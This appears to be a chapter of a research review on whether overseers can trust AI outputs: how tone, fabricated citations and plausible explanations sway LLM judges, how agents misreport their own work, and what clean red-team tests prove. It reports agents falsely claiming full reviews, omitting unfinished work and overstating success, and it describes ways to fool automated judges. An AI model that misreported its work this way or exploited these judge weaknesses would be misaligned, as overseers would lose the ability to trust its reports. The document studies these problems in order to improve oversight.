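The harm also depends on which answers a model hedges and what readers can do about them. In the comparison of models described earlier, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a model that hedges at those rates will hedge about seven wrong answers and eight right ones. An overseer who rejects all 15 avoids seven errors but loses eight correct answers, so she is slightly worse off if both mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, she avoids about 22 units of harm and causes about eight.

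She does better still if she can check the hedged answers instead of rejecting them. She then catches the same seven errors and keeps the eight correct answers, but has to spend time on 15 checks. She still misses the other 23 wrong answers because they aren't hedged.

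## Are automated judges swayed by tone?

Wording affects automated judges, but not always in the way it affects people. In 2024, most judges marked answers down for hedges and, to a lesser extent, for emphatic expressions of certainty, so they favored plain statements. Newer judges seem less swayed by confident wording, but fabricated citations and plausible explanations still mislead many of them.

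Whether tone sways LLM judges matters for human oversight because organizations use these judges, language models that grade or approve other models' outputs, so that people have less to read. An overseer may see only the outputs that a judge has passed, or only a score. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers and hedges 20 of them. If the judge passes 95% of the plain answers and 48% of the hedged ones, the overseer sees about 86 answers, about ten of them hedged. The model then appears more confident than it was, and the overseer has no way to tell.

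### Hedges and boosters

Those two pass rates come from EMBER, a benchmark that *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes as the first test of how such wording affects LLM judges. The researchers took 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot to factual questions. People had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then added hedges or boosters, drawn from the 20 most common of each in model outputs, and human annotators corrected any that read unnaturally. Five LLM judges received the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. They could do this by comparing the two answers, without considering tone.

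Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 90.1% with boosters and 47.8% with hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7%, 91.2% and 73.7%. Hedges also increased the share of GPT-4's incorrect answers that GPT-4o rejected, but only from 82.1% to 88.6%, so much of the effect was a greater tendency to reject answers whether or not they were correct. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged.

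Part of the penalty may come from judges interpreting the hedges literally. One inserted phrase was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but," which a judge could reasonably treat as declining to answer.

In the second part of EMBER, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. The researchers varied the wording of both responses and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. The table shows how often three of the judges chose the correct response.

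| Correct response | Incorrect response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Boosted | Plain | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Plain | Boosted | 84.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Hedged | Boosted | 52.2% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

Adding a booster to the correct response made all five judges less likely to choose it. They preferred plain wording to boosters and boosters to hedges, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found in the reward model they tested.

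The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. As a judge, Llama-3-70B chose the stronger of two OpenAI models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to that model's outputs. A developer who relied on this judge could reject the better model because its answers were hedged.

Nine people also graded a sample of the answers, each grading 100 in one of the three wordings. Their accuracy was 87.3% with plain wording, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges. They had the reference answers too, so this does not contradict the earlier findings that tone sways people who don't know the answer. It suggests that people can ignore tone when they have a reference answer to check against. Most of the 2024 judges were less able to do so.

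### Newer judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three newer judges 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong one sounded certain and the correct one sounded doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The researchers do not report results for the same pairs without the added wording, so it is unclear how many of the errors tone caused. The questions came from a public set released in 2022, so the judges may already have known many of the answers.

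Fabricated citations lowered accuracy much more. When the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma, which is roughly chance. Because an invented citation is false content as well as confident tone, checking sources would prevent more of these errors than correcting for boosters.

Warning the judges about citations in advance raised these figures to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking them to review their verdicts afterward helped less. In its reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased. The benefit of warnings may be overstated, because only wrong answers carried the added citations. A judge could have improved its score by distrusting every citation, which would work poorly when answers cite real evidence.

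### Persuasion and plausible explanations

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language could raise the scores of wrong solutions to mathematics problems in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They added short, mathematically irrelevant appeals to the solutions, such as flattery of the judge or claims of expert approval. Fourteen automated judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

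The effects were small and uneven. A single appeal raised GPT-3.5-turbo's scores by at most 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Changes in GPT-4o's scores ranged from −6.5% to +4.2%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and problem set. Combining two appeals had a larger effect on the one judge tested this way. Telling judges to ignore persuasion helped only partly, and asking them for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the problem worse.

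GPT-3.5-turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 points even without a persuasive appeal. Some partial credit may be fair, but an overseer who saw only these scores would have been misled with or without the appeal.

An ordinary explanation can sway a judge about as much as open persuasion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct, changing only the explanation that came with each answer.

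| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the additional right answers they accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones.

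Forceful language does not explain the effect. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the amount of rhetoric in an argument did not correlate with how much it misled the judges. Generic text that gave no reasons for the answer made them slightly more likely to reject it. The judges seem to have responded to reasons that supported the answer, even when the image contradicted those reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite effect, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

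*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that fabricated signs of progress in an AI agent's reasoning misled automated judges more than changes to the reasoning's style did.

### Accounts of an agent's work

Agents often describe the steps they took, and these accounts can make a judge more suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested this with requests for restaurants that met several criteria, such as low prices and good service. Five judges received the candidate restaurants, excerpts from reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which met either every criterion or all but one. When the recommendation failed a criterion, the reviews always included evidence of the failure.

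The researchers wrote the accounts from templates, so none recorded real work. Some recommendations came with no account, some with a four-step summary, and others with a longer account that described a check of each criterion. The fullest version also described a second check of one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion it failed.

The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whichever account they saw. A false claim of verification therefore did not hide errors that the reviews plainly revealed, though it might hide errors that are harder to find. But three of the judges rejected many more correct recommendations when they saw the fullest account than when they saw none. In half the trials, each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

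| Judge | Correct recommendations rejected, unlabeled reviews | Correct recommendations rejected, labeled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58%, rising to 96% | 25%, rising to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53%, rising to 75% | 26%, rising to 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37%, rising to 58% | 5%, rising to 30% |

For the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the increases were smaller and not statistically significant.

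When the reviews had no labels, about 60% of the judges' reasons for rejecting correct work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this complaint, but judges still rejected correct work more often when the accounts were fuller. Some judges treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to the claims of verification rather than to length, partly because Qwen's false rejection rate was slightly lower with the longest account (96%) than with the next longest (98%). This is weak evidence because both rates are close to the maximum. A better test would add irrelevant text of the same length.

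A detailed account leads the judges to reject more recommendations, both right and wrong, so it is worth including only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. With unlabeled reviews and 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, the judges would miss about seven errors and reject 195 correct recommendations if they saw no account. With a detailed account, they would miss no errors but reject 300 correct recommendations.

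Cai's judges became more lenient when they saw explanations, while Chen's became stricter. This may be because Chen and colleagues warned their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims, so each added claim was another one the judges might fail to confirm. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, which could explain the difference instead.

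Records of real agents provide evidence that automated judges place too much trust in confident claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had five judges decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Records with confident claims of completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Advani did not assign the wording at random, so other features of the records may have contributed to the difference. Removing the agent's closing message did not solve the problem. Under every set of instructions, the judges' AUROC for separating false claims of success from real successes was 0.65 or lower.

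### Judges' confidence in their own verdicts

A judge's errors would do less harm if its stated confidence were lower when it was wrong, because an organization could then send the low-confidence cases to people. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) recommends this use for well-calibrated judges.

In the restaurant experiment, a confidence threshold would have helped separate false rejections from correct acceptances for some judges, but not for Qwen, which most needed it. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The other judges were less confident in their wrong rejections than in their correct acceptances, by 15.7 points for Gemma, 13.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 for MiniMax.

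Overconfidence is also common when judges compare difficult answers. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose between a correct and a subtly incorrect answer and state their confidence. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was right 77% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 12 points. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with an error of 39 points. Some models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the scoring counted unclear replies as wrong. If so, the figures exaggerate those models' overconfidence.

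A panel of judges offers limited protection, because different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three LLM judges repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors that another kind of automated judge made on one set of tasks. An overseer who saw all the judges agree could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

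### Screening confident text

Automated judges and people both respond less favorably to hedged statements, but they differ somewhat in how they respond to boosters and formatting. People rely on plain and boosted statements about equally, or slightly more on plain ones, whereas the EMBER judges also penalized boosters when they had the correct answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who read the same 30 pairs preferred it 57% of the time on average. An overseer therefore cannot use her own impression of an output to predict whether a judge will favor it.

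Judges also differ from one another, mainly in which qualities they reward. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges on qualities such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. So two judges might both rate an answer as hedged, but only one might mark it down. An organization should test the judge it plans to use with correct and incorrect outputs in several wordings, and measure the errors on each separately.

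The judge also needs evidence beyond the final text. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in an automated support desk that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs.

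An automated judge can check the evidence and still give more weight to a trusted source. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed an agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, then failed the work because of a false note from a supposed expert claiming it was wrong.

To look for errors caused by tone, an overseer can check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. If the judge penalizes hedges, it will reject some correct answers only because they express doubt, and a review of accepted outputs alone would miss them.

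## Can an agent's report on its own work be trusted?

An overseer should check an agent's report on its own work before accepting it. When agents leave part of a long job undone, they usually do not disclose this in their reports. Comparing the report with the log of the agent's actions exposes many false claims, and software can now do much of this comparison.

### Why overseers read the report instead of the log

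According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a person supervising an agent would have to follow its written reasoning, changing plans, tool use, and exchanges with other components. An agent produces all this faster than anyone can review it. It may also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

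An agent's final report is short and arrives when the overseer has to decide. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that other agents also rely on the report when they resume the work in a later session. If the first reader misses a false claim, nobody may check it later, because whoever continues the work starts from the report.

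### Overclaims, tone and errors about the world

An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond the speaker's own records. If an agent opened only one file, "I read all 240 files" is an overclaim, even though it contains no booster such as "definitely". "I think I read all 240 files" would also be an overclaim, so removing confident wording does not solve the problem.

An overclaim also differs from a factual error. Suppose an agent looks up a company's revenue in a database that contains a mistake, and reports the figure it found. The figure is wrong, but the agent's records support its account. If the agent instead guesses the figure and writes that it came from the database, it has overclaimed, even if the guess is right. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, judges each claim separately on whether the agent's records support it and whether it is true.

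### Counting unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents report their work accurately when nothing prevents them from finishing it. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each, the agent reviews a set of files, writes a short brief and explains how it scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether the agent would find them.

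| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release payments software | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the first three tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding programs, and the four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Smyth and colleagues recorded the result of every tool call and checked which files' contents had reached the model.

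Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs (52.8%), they explicitly claimed a full review. In another 213 (27.5%), they did not mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the 774 runs. The table shows how often four of the models produced each kind.

| Model | Opened every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
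|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

An evaluator who counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 best of the twelve models, although more than half its reports left out the gap in its work. Such omissions can be hard to spot. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules," which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Other reports were false. Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Claude Opus 5 gave a better report, stating how many proofs it had read line by line and naming the largest unread group as the main gap.

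An agent's claim of full review was weak evidence that the review had happened. Only 366 agents opened every file, so at most 47% of the 775 reports that claimed full review could have been correct.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claim did not cause the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more defects (76.8%), probably in part because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. But their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that disclosed no gap, including those that had opened every file, missed 45% of the defects.

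### How OverclaimBench defines reading

OverclaimBench counts a file as opened if the model received even one line that appears in no other file. The line can appear in a search result or be read by a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for the first. Only 19.3% of runs covered every line. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark counted the run as complete.

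This rule favors the agents, but the definition of a complete run is strict. An agent that opens 518 of 519 files and claims to have read them all counts as overclaiming, even though the gap may not matter. Such near misses do not explain the overall result, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

Deciding whether a report discloses a gap takes interpretation, so Smyth and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it the agent's final text and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. They had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had falsely claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap, which does not affect the 80.4% total. The retest measured the judge's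 consistency but not whether people would agree with it.

The rates come from demanding tasks and should not be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased comparisons between models.

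An agent can also open a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In those runs it reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Counting opened files cannot catch this kind of overclaim.

### False claims in everyday programming

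Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents doing real work. They looked for cases where a programmer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. After comparing the claims with the agents' records, they classified 339 of them, some into more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
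|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible cause of missing sound as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent cited a health check of an older version as proof that a new fix was working |

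Much of the work behind these claims was real. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the changes to the wrong place. The test results would have given an overseer good evidence that the code worked, but not that it had reached its destination.

The 69.3% figure describes false claims that programmers noticed and agents admitted. A programmer soon finds out that a feature doesn't work when she tries to use it, but she may never question a wrong count or explanation. Overstated success may therefore be a smaller share of all false claims.

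To find out how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100. The true share could be higher because not every claim could be settled from the records. The programmers had chosen to publish their logs, so the result may not hold for private company projects.

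### Do programmers notice?

These results do not show what share of false claims programmers notice. Every case in the set of 339 began with a challenge, so programmers had noticed all of those claims. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the false claims in the random sample the programmers challenged. The larger analysis they cite, by Tang and colleagues, also identified false reports through programmers' corrections.

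Programmers often discovered the problem by using the product. In one case, an agent reported fixing a database, but the user saw the same errors after restarting the server. Using the product would not reveal a disabled fraud alarm, like the one planted in OverclaimBench, until the alarm was needed.

After a programmer challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from her and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the average. These times leave out the programmer's reading and thinking between messages.

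### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, files and the feedback they had received. The agents claimed completion in 40 of the 61 final reports and admitted partial completion or failure in the other 21. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the other 21.

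If the nine false reports had been spread at random over the 61 reports, there would have been a less than 2% chance that all nine were among the 40 claims of completion. But 21 admissions are too few to show that admissions are always accurate. Even if 13% of admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in 20.

In one of the nine reports, the model Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and that all citations resolved. One round earlier, a judge had scored both of the agent's test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. In another report, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

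Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if it contradicted the agent's own records. An agent could truthfully report that its product passed the visible tests, even if the product later failed hidden ones. Such failures were common. Eleven products scored at least 90 out of 100 in development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden tests. An accurate report can therefore describe work that doesn't meet the customer's needs.

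The coding agents overclaimed, and so did the agents they delivered. In 13 of the 33 runs that added features to existing agents, the resulting agent reported at least one outcome that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had saved a change exactly once when it had not saved it at all.

### What AI companies measure

AI companies have themselves begun to measure false claims that a task is complete. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores these claims in the system cards (documents describing how it tested each model) for its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors observed in coding work.

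OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. That figure combines different kinds of misbehavior, so false completion claims may have fallen by more or less than half, or not at all. Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra.

Astra also scored 0.0% on an OpenAI test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The news outlet Transformer quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was not encouraged that specific misbehaviors had dropped from high rates to almost zero. A company that trains a model against the behaviors it tests for may reduce those behaviors without making the model more honest elsewhere. Independent tests on unfamiliar tasks would help show whether the model had become more honest in general or only on the behaviors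 tested.

### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards work that looks finished. On an easy job, an agent that reports completion has usually done the work. On a long one, the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it doesn't. If the grader sees only the final report, admitting that the work is unfinished can score lower than falsely claiming success. RLHF can discourage hedges in a similar way.

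The training tasks may also have been so easy that agents always finished them. Training would then never have penalized a false claim of completion, and the habit of claiming completion would lead to false reports only on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Some outside evidence supports the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, an earlier reasoning model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its simulations did not become more accurate.

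OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, to reduce false claims like o3's. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tasks that are merely long. Its effect is unknown because no version of the models without it is available for comparison.

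Delegation creates a further risk, because the main agent may see only a subagent's summary of its work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them." To test the effect of delegation, they ran six models on the same tasks 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
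|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened every file | 43% | 68% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, so an overseer would have received fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent was less likely to disclose the gaps in its report. Unverified summaries could explain this, but the experiment did not test that explanation. These gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook.

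### Linking claims to logged actions

If a report links each claim to the logged action behind it, the overseer can check the important claims without reading the whole log. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and connects the agent's final claims to the commands, files and outputs that support them. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), each claim has a receipt containing the exact quotation from the log, its position and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text).

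Agents seem to need instructions to cite their evidence properly. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent examined 100 recorded workflows and identified all 44 into which the researchers had introduced a failure. When the auditor had to follow a set report format, 97.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's citations led to an actual record, as did 95.9% of Kimi K2.6's. Without the format, 48.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's citations did. Even when a citation leads to a record, the overseer still has to decide whether the record supports the claim.

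Some claims can't be checked even with a complete log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) explains that a log can show what an agent sent to a tool and what came back, but the agent's explanation is evidence only of what the agent wrote. If the log doesn't show which document an instruction came from, two reviewers can't establish the source by agreeing on it.

### Comparing the report with the log automatically

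Software can also check a report before anyone reads it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims they had already labeled, and compared its results with those of the same model when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

| | False claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
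|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

These rates imply that about one in five of the claims was false or unsupported. For every 100 claims, FaithDetector would flag about 20, 18 of them correctly, and miss about three problems. In one report, it flagged a promised "infinite scroll" that was really a "Load more" button. It also wrongly flagged a claim about a file that an installation program normally creates, because the log did not separately confirm that the file existed.

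Yang and colleagues tested the detector only on public projects, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also warn that their labels could share some of its errors. They caution against using such a detector carelessly in training, because agents might learn to evade it. If training penalized only false claims, agents could improve their scores by not mentioning gaps in their work, as Grok-4.6 often did. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the work and checking for excessive hedging as well as overstatement.

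A simpler check would help with jobs like those in OverclaimBench. A program that doesn't use a language model could print "41 of 100 files opened" beside the agent's report. The overseer would then know that a claim of full review was false, but not whether the agent had understood the files it opened.

All these checks depend on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test. The investigation found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) accordingly requires a checkable claim to specify who writes the records that would show whether it is true. If the agent can edit those records, they are weak evidence for its report, so a separate program should write the log and store it where the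 agent can't change it.

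## Do evaluators' reports claim more than their tests show?

Some reports claim more than their tests show. The best-documented cases are academic papers, about half of which state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models they tested. AI companies' reports on their own models more often omit information than overclaim. Because of these omissions, readers often can't tell how strong the evidence for a conclusion is, but this doesn't prove that the conclusion is too strong.

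### From a score to a release decision

An evaluation goes from a test result to a decision through a series of statements, each requiring more assumptions than the one before. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 520 requests for harmful help and finds no harmful output.

| Statement | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| "The model gave no harmful output in 520 prompts" | The scoring caught every harmful output |
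| "The model rarely gives harmful outputs" | Other prompts are like the ones in the test |
| "The risk of misuse is low" | Few people will get around the model's refusals, and those who do will cause little harm |
| "The model is safe to release" | The remaining risk is acceptable |

None of these sentences contains a booster such as "certainly," but only the first includes the words "in 520 prompts," which were the reader's main clue to how much the test could show.

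### What a clean test proves

If a model gives harmful outputs at a rate $p$ and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{520}$. The evaluator can work out the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/520} \approx 0.0057.$$

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.58%. At a rate just under that limit, a million similar prompts would still produce more than 5,000 harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a rate of 0.1% would get through the test with no harmful outputs 59% of the time.

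Test prompts are often not independent, because writers produce many of them from the same templates. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten and responses within a group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The limit would rise to about 1.1%.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model that refused every harmful request in English but obeyed every one in Zulu would show no failures in an English test of any size. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

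### A clean result and a single harmful output

Kaur also compares how far a clean result and a single harmful output should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator is deciding between two possible rates of harmful output, $p$ and half of $p$. A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds that the higher rate is the true one by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n},$$

and exactly one harmful output multiplies them by

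$$\Lambda_1 = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table applies these formulas to 520 prompts and an evaluator who starts out thinking that the two rates are equally likely.

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result | Chance of the higher rate after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

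Kaur concludes that the clean result is stronger evidence than the harmful output when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence when it is below that. In the first row, both results favor the lower rate. A model that gives harmful outputs 1% of the time would give about five in 520 prompts, so even finding one suggests a lower rate. But that lower rate is still one harmful output in every 200 prompts, which might be far too many for a serious harm, so Kaur's conclusion doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh proof of danger.

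A clean result is very weak evidence when the harm is rare. In the last row, it lowers the evaluator's probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%, and she would need clean results on about 46,000 prompts to cut the odds of that rate tenfold. Kaur argues that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence when a harm is too rare for any practical test. Nobody has good estimates of how rare the most catastrophic outputs are, so it is unclear which harms are too rare to test for.

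A harmful output that the evaluator can reproduce also shows that the model is able to produce it, whereas testing any number of prompts without getting that output can't show that the model is unable to.

Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts allows. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one-ninth of what they were. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. A team that reports no successful attacks therefore needs to say how often its methods succeed against models known to be unsafe and how often they succeed against safe ones. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could be used to measure the first rate, but almost none report it.

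### How doubts add up in a safety case

A developer may combine many tests into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument's main conclusion is usually a plain statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part of such an argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

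They took one small part of a safety case on cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer had to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five and shut the model down within one. The argument had seven elements: the evidence for each of these three steps, an assumption that each piece of evidence was good enough, and an assumption that the three steps together were sufficient.

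If the seven elements are independent and the developer has the same confidence $p$ in each, the confidence in the whole is $p^7$. To reach 95% overall, she needs

$$p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993,$$

or 99.3% confidence in every element. If she were 95% sure of each one, she could be only 70% sure of the whole.

The elements are unlikely to be independent, since the same team and budget may support all three steps. With 95% confidence in each element, overall confidence could range from 65%, if no two elements ever failed together, to 95%, if they always failed together. Shared causes of failure therefore make this kind of argument stronger than it would be if the elements failed independently.

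Two safeguards that back each other up and each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if the same attacks defeat both. A developer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore be too optimistic about backup safeguards, and too pessimistic about parts of a safety case where several claims must all be true.

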